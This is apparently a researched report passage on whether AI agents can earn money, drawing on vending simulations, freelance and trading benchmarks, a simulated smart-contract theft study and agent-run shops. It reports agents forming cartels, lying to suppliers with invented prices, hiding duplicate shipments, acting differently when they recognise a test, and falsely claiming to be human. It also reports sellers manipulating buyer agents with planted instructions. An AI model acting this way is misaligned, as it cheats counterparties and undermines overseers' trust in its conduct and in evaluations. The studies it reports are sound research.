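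It isn't clear that collusion made the agents more money. Claude Opus 5 came second in July, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. In September, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 played four games without colluding, and even the last-placed model averaged $7,930. These were newer models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the cartels, but it shows that agents can do well in the Arena without a cartel.

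### Invented quotes

False statements to suppliers were common in the solo test too. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if its reasoning shows it made up the number on purpose.

In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discounted price it had asked for and been refused. The new supplier matched the false price, which cut the agent's cost per can by about a quarter. In another run, the model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its old distributor's price list. Grok 4.7 also invented quotes and wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it also kept goods it hadn't been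 charged for.

The instructions probably encourage this, because the agent is told that it will be judged only on its bank balance, and every refund it refuses improves its score. But they can't be the whole explanation. GPT-6 Astra had the same instructions, never lied according to Andon Labs, and made more money than any of the models that did. A sponsor who gives an agent a profit target therefore can't assume that it will bargain honestly, or that it has to be dishonest to get good results.

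It is also unclear whether the models treat the simulation as real. Claude Fable 5.2, which came twelfth with $9,628, recognised the test and recalled from the published paper that each product has an elasticity, a reference price and a level of base sales. According to 新智元, it treated supplier bankruptcies as traps and complaints as exam questions. It also placed small orders, missed wholesale discounts and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks its caution explains only part of the poor score. A model that suspects a test might behave worse than it would in a real shop, because nobody gets hurt, or better, because someone is watching, and the test can't show which.

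### Agents as buyers

A vending agent can learn over months which of its few suppliers to trust, but a shopping agent often has to choose between sellers it has never dealt with. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to study this. Some agents act for customers and others for businesses. A customer's agent searches for suitable businesses, asks them questions, perhaps negotiates, and pays for one of the offers.

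The customers and businesses are synthetic, so the researchers know what each customer wants and which offer would be best. They can add up what the purchases were worth to the customers, subtract what the customers paid, and compare the result with the best possible outcome.

The strongest models came close to that outcome, but only when the search tool returned the right businesses. Their results became much worse as the market grew. Most models contacted only a few businesses even when the search returned more, so longer lists mainly made them more likely to miss the best one.

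All the models also tended to accept the first offer they received. Answering quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. A business run by an agent can answer within seconds at any hour, so it could take customers from better but slower competitors in a market where most buyers take the first offer.

The researchers also let some businesses manipulate the buyers, for example with false credentials, invented popularity or text written to pass as an instruction to the buyer's model. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these attempts, while GPT-4o could be made to send all its payments to the manipulative business. Both models are now well out of date, and Vending-Bench 2 suggests that newer ones cope better with dishonesty, since they make a profit despite dishonest suppliers. But in that benchmark they have months to recover from a bad supplier, while a shopping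 agent may deal with a seller only once.

### No identity checks and no closed accounts

The agent in Vending-Bench 2 begins its year with nearly everything that the bakery's agent had to obtain. According to its instructions, it works for a company called Vendings and Stuff. It has an email address, a storage room, a machine in a good location and a bank account that receives card payments within a day. No bank asks who owns the account, and no wholesaler requires a business registration before delivering. The test therefore measures how well the agent earns and spends money, but not whether banks and wholesalers would accept it as a customer.

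In the simulation, nobody closes the agent's account or withholds its earnings either, whatever it does. A real card company might stop serving a merchant that refused nearly all refunds, and a real supplier might warn others about a buyer who kept goods without paying. Some conduct that increases the agent's balance in the simulation could therefore put a real shop out of business.

The customer formula is probably the easiest part of the simulation for an agent. It responds sensibly to every price and changes little over the year, and an agent that experiments for long enough can work it out. Andon Labs' estimate of a good strategy assumes that the agent learns this way. In Project Vend and Andon Market, where agents ran real shops, customers also haggled, stole, asked for things that the shops didn't stock and told the agents that they had been promised a discount.

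## Freelance work and trading as sources of income

Freelance clients are harder to satisfy than the simulated customers in Vending-Bench because they inspect the finished work and can refuse to pay for it. Several research groups have given AI agents jobs that people had previously done for money, then added up the prices of the jobs the agents completed. They often call the total "earnings", although nobody pays the agents.

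### Software jobs with price tags

OpenAI published an early test of this kind, SWE-Lancer, in February 2025. It consists of over 1,400 software tasks from Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, with payouts totaling $1 million. Leading models failed most of the tasks, according to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025). OpenAI reported that the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, "earned" about $400,000. Part of the money was for management tasks, in which the model only had to choose between proposals that people had written. OpenAI did not subtract the cost of inference from the total.

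*Can AI Freelancers Compete?* followed in May 2025 with over 1,100 programming tasks that a computer can grade. The task prices are estimates. The paper gives an average of around $306 and a total of roughly $1.6 million, but 1,100 tasks at $306 come to about $340,000. "Earnings" on such a test depend heavily on how its makers set the prices.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date. METR found that agents in 2026 complete days- or weeks-long software projects when progress is easy to check, which suggests that current models would solve many more of the SWE-Lancer tasks. But programming is unusually well suited to agents, and most freelancers do other kinds of work.

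### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested a broader range of work. The researchers, mostly from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, hired 358 experienced Upwork freelancers and bought samples of their past work. The 240 projects they kept, some of which came from other sources, include work in architecture, product design, video, audio, games and data analysis. Each project has a client's brief, any files the freelancer needed and the work the freelancer delivered.

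The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. The average price was $633 and the median $200, so a few large commissions account for much of the money. One project was to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, with only the voiceover supplied. Another was to produce a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom from a scanned plan and some photographs.

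For each project, three human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. They agreed 94.4% of the time in the original study, and the researchers rechecked all the work the evaluators had accepted.

At launch in October 2025, the best agent was Manus, a commercial product, which successfully completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Many of the failures were obvious, such as videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

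By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had raised the best score to 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a figure from before the evaluators had judged all the projects.

The increase probably has other causes besides better models. The newer agents could use more than 30 professional applications, work for up to 24 hours and spend more on inference. A second agent criticised each deliverable as a demanding client might, and the first agent then revised it. The Center for AI Safety found this especially useful because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work.

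The same announcement describes an attempt to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge accepted about as much work as people did from the older models used to calibrate it, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the human figure. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this. A busy client might not open it either, and might discover the problem only after paying.

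### What the accepted projects were worth

The six projects that Manus completed had originally cost $1,720, out of $143,991 for all 240 projects. That is 1.2% of the money for 2.5% of the projects, so Manus succeeded mainly on cheap ones. Mazeika and colleagues report that the agents' deliverables cost an average of $2.34 each to generate, so attempting all 240 projects would cost about $560. The table subtracts this amount from each agent's total, which makes the results approximate because some agents cost more to run than others.

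| Agent, October 2025 | Success rate | Value of accepted work | Left after inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 | $1,160 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | $720 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 | $620 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 | $300 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | $520 | −$40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | $210 | −$350 |

A success rate of 2.5% can therefore cover the cost of inference, although it could not in the earlier example, which used invented prices. The projects Manus completed were worth almost $290 each, compared with $100 in the example, and its attempts were probably cheaper. However, Manus would also have sent clients 234 unacceptable deliverables. The evaluators needed 11.4 minutes on average to judge a deliverable, so at that rate clients would have spent over 40 hours reviewing them.

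It is harder to say whether Claude Fable 5 would make a profit. The Center for AI Safety let it spend up to $150 on each project, and the other two models up to $50. Fable 5's 38 accepted projects would be worth about $22,800 if their prices were average for the test, or $10,900 if they were as cheap as the ones Manus completed. Over 240 attempts, that averages $95 or $45 each. If Fable 5 usually spent close to its limit, it would lose money despite succeeding six times as often as Manus. If it typically spent $20, it would make several thousand dollars.

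An agent that could predict which of the 240 projects it would fail could skip them, as a human freelancer would, and save most of this cost. But it couldn't do this just by picking the quick jobs, because the Center for AI Safety found that the models' success rates did not fall as projects took people longer. An agent may be unable to transcribe music that a professional could transcribe quickly, yet a current model can finish in minutes coding work that would take a person hours. METR's time horizons, which rank tasks by how long they take people, are therefore a poor guide to which freelance jobs an agent could do.

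### Good marks and finished projects

Agents look much more employable on other tests. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, and reports that the best models were already approaching the quality of experts' work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that GPT-5.2 later matched the experts on this test, but that AI's economic impact remained muted.

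The same GPT-5.2 completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, according to Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. One reason for the difference is that the jobs are larger. Mazeika and colleagues describe the GDPval tasks as specific kinds of work that many professions share, such as writing and web research, whereas their own projects require delivering everything the client ordered. The other reason is that the Remote Labor Index includes a lot of design, video and 3D modelling. Its makers left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, so its scores probably understate what agents could do across the whole freelance market.

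Even a complete project in the Remote Labor Index is more clearly defined than most paid work. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They concluded that a high score would not mean that AI can take over a profession, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained.

Epoch AI then tested models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research, which require a model to gather the context itself. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average in October. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. An agent can score 65% and still earn nothing, because a client who orders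 a floor plan for a fixed price rarely pays 65% of that price for a plan that misses a third of the requirements.

### Finding clients and getting paid

All of these tests begin after somebody has found the job and end before anybody pays for it. The agents don't write proposals, negotiate a price or hold a freelancer account. The Remote Labor Index also excludes work that requires contact with the client, and its standard instructions tell agents not to ask questions. Being unable to ask makes some projects harder, because a freelancer who is unsure what the client wants would normally check. But the agents also don't have to deal with meetings, clients who change their minds, or arguments about whether the work matches the brief.

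Reputation would be a serious obstacle. The freelancers who supplied the projects had completed 89 earlier jobs on average, and a new account has no history. An agent that fails five times out of six would soon have a bad reputation. A sponsor could prevent this by checking every piece of work and sending clients only the good results. The sponsor would probably also have to hold the account that receives the money.

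The market for small jobs is shrinking too. Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less, according to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Huxiu. The median project in the Remote Labor Index falls well within that range. Huxiu also cites the data firm Vollna's count of more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025. New projects fell in 11 of the 12 main categories, including by 32% in writing and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the market as a whole.

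Some of this decline may have other causes, because a count of job posts doesn't show why clients stopped posting. But the pattern is unfavorable for an agent that tries to support itself through freelance work. Writing is one of the things agents do best, and a client who knows this can get the text from a chatbot for almost nothing. The agent therefore competes with the client's own chatbot subscription as well as with other freelancers.

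Demand for work that involves AI is growing, but the evidence on prices is mixed. Huxiu reports that Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while average income per contract fell by 13%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects, though both companies benefit from the impression that AI creates work. The two findings can both be true because they cover different groups of jobs and a client's budget isn't the same as a freelancer's income. Larger projects are a doubtful opportunity for an agent working alone, because Huxiu reports that almost half of the AI-related IT projects ask for expert experience.

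### Trading

A trader needs no clients, and on some cryptocurrency exchanges a self-custodied wallet is enough to start. If language models could trade profitably, an agent could avoid much of what makes freelance work difficult. Some studies claim that they can. *StockBench* (2025) tested models on US stocks over four months and found that most did better than buying and holding the stocks, which returned 0.4%. Several models returned more than 2%.

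Investors judge whether such a result reflects skill by dividing the return into beta and alpha. Beta is the part that comes from owning assets that move with the market, which anyone can get from a cheap index fund. Alpha is the rest, and only alpha is evidence that the trader chose well. If the market rises by 10% and an agent makes 10% by holding the average stock, its whole return is beta and its alpha is zero.

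*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes a test to separate the two. The test replays three periods in the US stock market: a rally, a bear market and a crash. A model may remember from its training which companies did well, so Wang ran each period with and without the companies' names. The agents saw each headline only after the minute it was published. Wang compared their decisions with random choices from the same day and industry.

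The agents bought the stocks with the most positive news, but they earned just as much when Wang removed the headlines. They were better at following instructions than at profiting from news, and a single rule about holding cash reduced the share of its money that one GPT-based agent kept in stocks by 30.3 percentage points. A sponsor who already has a good strategy might therefore find an agent useful for carrying it out.

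Chance also made a large difference. When Wang ran the same model twice and changed only the random seed, the number that determines its random choices, the two results differed by 5.2 percentage points on average, more than the typical winner's advantage in *StockBench*. If returns there vary as much and follow a bell curve, distinguishing a two-point advantage from luck would take about twenty runs. Those runs would all cover the same four months, so a model that happened to prefer the right industry would look skilful in every one. A convincing test therefore also needs many different periods.

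Tests at live prices avoid the problem of memory, because the outcome is still unknown when the model trades. Their results are just as uneven. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), one type of agent lost 38.7% on Tesla shares with one model and gained 21.9% with another. The study concludes that agents can trade profitably, but no model did best across all the assets. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran for 50 days and found that success in one market did not carry over to others. Each model might have its own speciality, but this result would also be expected if the winners were mostly lucky.

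The largest record of AI agents trading with real money comes from DX Terminal Pro, a platform where agents traded users' own cryptocurrency. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 accounts that traded 12 meme coins for 21 days in February and March 2026. All of the accounts used the same model, Qwen3-235B, but users could adjust the settings and write their own strategies. The agents showed no ability to predict whether prices would rise or fall.

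With so many accounts, the random differences between them largely cancel out, so the finding that they showed no skill on average is fairly solid for those three weeks. It is weaker evidence about other models or calmer markets. In a group this large, individual success stories are nearly worthless as evidence of skill. If each account had an even chance of making money in any week, about 440 would make money three weeks in a row by chance.

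The platform's successor let users create agents that traded perpetuals, contracts for betting on an asset's price without owning it. Most of the agents' accounts held an imaginary $10,000 and traded at live prices, and only a small part of the money was real. Between June and August 2026, the agents as a group lost money and did worse than comparable retail traders.

An agent also has to pay to run its model. In DX Terminal Pro, the model ran 7.5 million times, or about 100 times a day for each account. If each run cost a tenth of a cent, an account would spend about $2 in three weeks. At one cent per run, it would spend $21, which is negligible for a $10,000 account but a fifth of a $100 account.

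Trading income depends on how much money the agent starts with. At a 5% annual return, an agent would need about $219,000 to cover the $30 a day in the earlier example. With that much money it wouldn't have to trade well, because an index fund might cover its expenses, but the income would come from money its sponsor gave it. An agent that starts with a few hundred dollars would need returns far higher than any these studies have shown to be repeatable.

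### Theft in simulation

Qu and colleagues warn that an agent could also turn to crime. In a study from late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured how much money AI could steal from smart contracts and how much the model cost to use. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. The researchers did the work in programmes run by Anthropic and MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. They ran all the attacks in simulation, so nobody lost any money.

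In the best-known part of the study, three models obtained a simulated $4.6 million from contracts that real criminals had robbed after the models' training data ended. This total is before costs, and it comes from contracts already known to be vulnerable. A thief would first have to search for such contracts, and most searches find nothing.

In a second experiment, which included that search, GPT-5 examined 2,849 recent contracts with no known weaknesses. It obtained a simulated $3,694 and cost about $3,476 to run, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions*. The profit was $218, or about 6% of the proceeds. Only two attacks succeeded, so with slightly worse luck the agent would have lost money. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and cheaper or more capable models could improve the margin considerably.

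The simulation left out the ways a real thief might fail to collect the money. Another attacker might take it first, the issuer of a stablecoin might freeze it, or an exchange might refuse to pay it out. The profit was $218 on proceeds of almost $3,700, so losing a tenth of the proceeds would have turned it into a loss.

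## Shops and other ventures run by agents with real money

Andon Labs, the start-up behind Vending-Bench, has also put agents in charge of an office snack shop, a gift shop and a café. These are the best-documented businesses that agents have run. They test an agent's judgement, because customers pay real money and can bargain, complain or try to trick it. They also test how much the agent depends on a sponsor, for example to sign the lease.

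### A fridge in Anthropic's office

The first venture was Project Vend, a small shop that Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run in its San Francisco office in spring 2025. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could search the web, but its email tool did not send real emails. Andon Labs staff played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and restocked the refrigerator. Claudius therefore never had to persuade an outside company to accept it as a customer.

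The shop lost money. An employee asked for a tungsten cube, and others soon wanted them too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and buying a large number of them caused the steepest fall in the shop's net worth. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. After an employee pointed this out, Claudius announced it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

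Customers paid through Venmo, a payment app, and for a time Claudius told them to send the money to an account that it had made up. This error would worry a bank more than bad pricing, because a shop can lose the whole payment rather than part of its margin.

Around 1 April the agent also began claiming to be human. It reported a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, said it had signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address, and promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic could not explain what triggered this. The staff corrected the agent and the shop kept running, but an ordinary supplier might have closed the account after receiving such messages.

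### Better tools and a lenient manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius, the shopkeeping agent, used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and orders, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. The project added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

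Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the manager tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which give up the whole price of an item instead of part of it. In a hypothetical shop selling $10 items, cutting 20% discounts from ten a week to two would save $16, but raising refunds from one a week to three would lose $20.

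When Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, the manager agreed about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic suspects that the business began to make money despite its manager. Both agents ran on the same model, so they shared many blind spots. The manager also made mistakes with figures. In one message it set a revenue target of $15,000, gave current revenue as $2,649.20 and put the gap at $12,287.25, about $64 too low.

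Checklists helped more. Anthropic told Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and the prices it quoted rose, the delivery times grew longer, and both became more realistic. A third agent, which designed custom merchandise, made a profit on some of the tungsten cubes, which became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser machine to engrave them in-house. Claudius had a sponsor that bought its equipment and stocked its shelves, which few small shops have, so the profits of phase two overstate what it could have earned by itself.

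A person also approved every purchase. Anthropic gave the agent a browser but withheld any way to pay, so phase two tested whether Claudius could choose what to buy, not how it would use a payment card. Claudius's legal mistakes suggest that this caution was sensible. An employee proposed fixing a price in advance for a large delivery of onions in January, and both agents were ready to agree until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone a job as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire.

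Anthropic acknowledges that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which partly explains the fall in discounts. It therefore let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try both set-ups in their newsroom. The reporters quickly manipulated the agent, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). A Bloomberg story in Accounting Today, *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, quotes the newspaper's summary that the agent gave away a PlayStation and ordered a live fish.

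### Andon Market

Andon Labs's next agent, Luna, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and manages Andon Market, a gift shop on Union Street in San Francisco that opened on 10 April 2026. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, gave Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit.

Luna set up much of the shop from a distance. It found painters and contractors on the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. It advertised jobs, interviewed candidates, hired two shop assistants and applied for credit. Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, lists the bank account, purchasing, stock and sales data among the things Luna controls. The post also mentions consignment deals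 with local artists, under which a shop normally pays the artist only after an item sells.

Ordinary businesses and job applicants were evidently willing to deal with Luna. Some applicants did not know at first that it was an AI, because it did not always tell them, and one remarked that its camera seemed to be off. But the painters got their money and the assistants got a proper employer, so none of them had to rely on Luna's own credit. Their willingness is therefore good evidence that an agent backed by a solvent company can find counterparties, but poor evidence about an agent without that backing.

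Luna was less good at running the shop day to day. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reported that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them on sale, and that its scheduling errors closed the shop for three days in April. The goods have no price tags, so customers have to ask Luna over a phone to learn, for example, that a mug costs $28, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026). The German retail publication etailment (2026) found a history book priced at $48 that normally sells for $25.

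Luna seldom refuses its staff anything. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which retells a *New York Times* report, says that Luna excused 27 late arrivals. Luna also approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. When an assistant asked for an advance on her pay, Luna offered to send it through Venmo, although it has no Venmo account. Claudius had invented a Venmo account a year earlier, so at least two models have made this error.

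In August, several outlets reported that Luna had fired a worker. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) shows that Luna made little of the decision itself. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, describes its ventures as having no human "decision-makers". That is too strong for this case, since people raised the question, approved Luna's recommendation and acted on it.

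### Where the $100,000 went

Reports of the shop's finances are hard to reconcile. In April, Bloomberg put the loss at about $13,000. In August, Entrepreneur reported that Luna was down $62,000. In September, etailment reported that a little over $60,000 of the original $100,000 remained after five months, so less than $40,000 was gone. It also reported about $20,000 in sales and about $20,000 in model costs, which Andon Labs has to pay to Anthropic. The shop cannot have recovered over $20,000 within weeks on sales this low, so either the August and September figures cover different things or one of them is wrong.

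Neither outlet breaks its total down, but the rent and wages allow a rough check. Five months of rent come to $37,500. Spider's Web gives wages of $22 to $24 an hour, so having one assistant on duty for eight hours every day at $23 an hour would cost about $28,000 over five months. Subtracting rent and wages from the $100,000 and adding all the sales would leave about $54,000, before paying for any stock or painting.

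A balance of a little over $60,000 is therefore hard to explain if every expense came out of the same account. Andon Labs probably pays some of the rent or wages separately. The August loss of $62,000 seems more likely to include all the costs, because four months of rent and wages come to about $52,000, and stock and building work, minus sales, could account for the rest. Alternatively, somebody may have confused the loss with the remaining balance, since the two figures are nearly the same.

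Neither total shows whether the shop's costs include the model fees. The fees are probably in addition to what Luna spent from its budget, since etailment describes them as a bill that Andon Labs has to pay.

The shop's sales of $20,000 in five months come to about $130 a day. One assistant costs $184 a day, so the shop would lose money even if its premises, model and stock were free.

Bloomberg reported Luna's estimate that it needed to make about $500 a day to break even. Rent and one assistant cost about $430 a day, so $500 is enough only if that figure is what remains after paying for stock. If stock costs half of what it sells for, the shop needs sales of about $860 a day, more than six times its actual sales. In April Luna predicted that the shop would be profitable within three months. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that the founders thought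 this unlikely, and the shop was not profitable by then.

Luna's model fees were surprisingly high, at about $20,000 in five months, as much as the shop took in. A simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 with GPT-6 Astra costs $810. The difference must be partly because a real shop generates far more for the model to read and answer. Luna has security cameras, email and a phone line, and it messages staff late at night and at weekends. Andon Labs also wants to study how the agent behaves, so it has little reason to economise. A commercial operator could probably run the shop with a cheaper model and switch it on less often, but the results might be worse.

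### The café in Stockholm

In the same month, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, which at first used Google's Gemini. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that after receiving the lease, Mona drew up a list of tasks, advertised jobs and hired two baristas within a few weeks. Mona also arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and secured a permit for outdoor seating, according to an Associated Press story cited in Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026).

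Ordering supplies went less well. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves and, in its first week of stocking up, 120 eggs for a café without a stove. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), Mona suggested using the high-speed oven until the baristas pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas later put its strangest purchases on a shelf for customers to see. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed repeated orders on the model's limited memory, since Mona forgets what it has bought once it can no longer see the record. That may explain the gloves but not the eggs, because Mona could have checked whether the kitchen could cook them without remembering past orders.

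By 12 May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, some of it on one-off set-up costs. Landymore concluded that Mona was driving the café out of business. Three days later PYMNTS described business as booming, citing sales of more than $4,000 in the first 14 days. One customer had paid $952 for 300 codes for other people to exchange for free coffee, and a start-up had paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the $4,000 includes both deals, they account for about 30% of it. A café without a famous manager would probably not have received either offer.

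The later figures are much worse. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café takes in. Ten sales at, say, $6 each would bring in $60, compared with almost $200 a day in the café's first two weeks, excluding the two special deals.

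Mona caused some of this decline itself. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese article on the same visit, reports that Mona stopped ordering fresh food in the summer after noticing that unsold pastries were going to waste. The only food left was a packaged chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Lunchtime customers now ask for something to eat and leave. Stopping the orders reduced waste, but pastries are part of a café's business, and a human manager would probably have ordered fewer rather than none. Andon Labs has since moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model, and in November the display case was still empty.

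### What the people supplied

In San Francisco, the founders had to help with more than the money. Petersson said they also helped Luna sign the lease and handle legal matters such as permits, which it sometimes struggled with, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). The table shows which work the agent did in each venture and which its sponsors did.

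| | Project Vend | Andon Market | Stockholm café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own work | Stock, prices, customer service | Stock, prices, contractors, choice of staff, rota, accounts | Stock, choice of staff, utilities, wholesale accounts |
| Company behind it | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
| Money and bank account | From the sponsors | $100,000 and an account from Andon Labs | $21,000 from Andon Labs |
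| Card | None; a person approved each purchase | From Andon Labs | Unclear |
| Lease | None; space in offices | Andon Labs signed | Andon Labs signed |
| Permits | Unclear | Andon Labs obtained them | Mona secured the one for outdoor seating |
| Employment contracts | Existing staff restocked the machines | Andon Labs is the employer | Presumably with Andon Labs |

The agents did a great deal of choosing, comparing and corresponding, and the sponsors supplied nearly everything that requires a legal person. The permit in Stockholm is a partial exception because the agent handled the application, although the permit presumably belongs to a company. The agents had the same kind of delegated access as with the bakery's website, but on a larger scale. The sponsors could end any of these businesses by withdrawing the money and accounts.

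The employment contracts also protect the staff from the agent. Andon Labs guarantees the pay of everyone who works at Andon Market, and if Luna cancels a shift, people at the company handle the wages. According to etailment, the company has had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law. An agent without a sponsor would have to find another employer for its staff, or workers willing to work without one, and nobody would be there to notice when it broke the rules.

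### How much three shops can prove

Nobody can say how much of the loss was due to Luna, because Andon Labs did not open a second shop on Union Street with a human manager, the same rent and the same $100,000. New shops often lose money at first, and a person might also have failed to sell enough to cover the $7,500 monthly rent. However, the rent cannot explain the whole loss, since sales did not cover even one assistant's wages.

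Andon Labs also gains from publicity whether or not its shops make money. It earns its income by testing AI models for their developers, and an AI shopkeeper advertises that service. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees "no clear purpose" for the shop beyond marketing. The founders told Observer that they wanted to find out what Luna can and cannot handle, and that they never expected the shop to be lucrative. The shop can serve both purposes. The interest in publicity probably distorts the anecdotes more than the finances, because a story like the 120 eggs attracts more attention than a month of correct invoices. The anecdotes therefore show what kinds of mistakes agents make, but not how often they make them.

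Novelty distorts both businesses' sales. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) calls Andon Market "part store and part social experiment", and Luna's post acknowledges that novelty brings people in only once. Newspapers on several continents have also given both businesses free advertising that an ordinary shop could not afford. This makes the losses more convincing than a profit would have been, since a shop with the same stock and no famous manager would probably have sold even less.

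Changes of model make progress hard to measure. Project Vend used three models, and its tools, instructions and customers changed along with them. The café switched to a different developer's model while its menu was shrinking. Luna's results come from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The record on Vending-Bench 2 has roughly doubled since February 2026, so a current model might well keep better track of its own policies and orders. It is less certain that it would also sell more. According to etailment, Petersson points to tests in which more ruthless models made more money. But GPT-6 Astra did well on Vending-Bench 2 without lying to suppliers.

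### Agents that collect money online

An agent that works only online doesn't need a lease or anyone to stock shelves. People have set up many such agents hoping they will cover their own costs, but little of their income is documented, and some of the largest sums they received were gifts.

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealander Andy Ayrey ran on the social network X, is probably the best-known example. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. Later that year somebody else created a meme coin called GOAT. The bot promoted it, and the coin's total value briefly exceeded $1 billion. Admirers also sent coins to the bot's wallet.

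Andreessen's $50,000 would pay for a lot of inference, but he gave it without buying anything. The coins are a harder case, because celebrities are paid to promote things and one could call that work. However, a wallet that sold a large holding quickly would push down the price. The break-even condition concerns expected revenue, so there must be a reason to expect more payments. Each additional chatbot with the same story would attract less attention, and eventually none.

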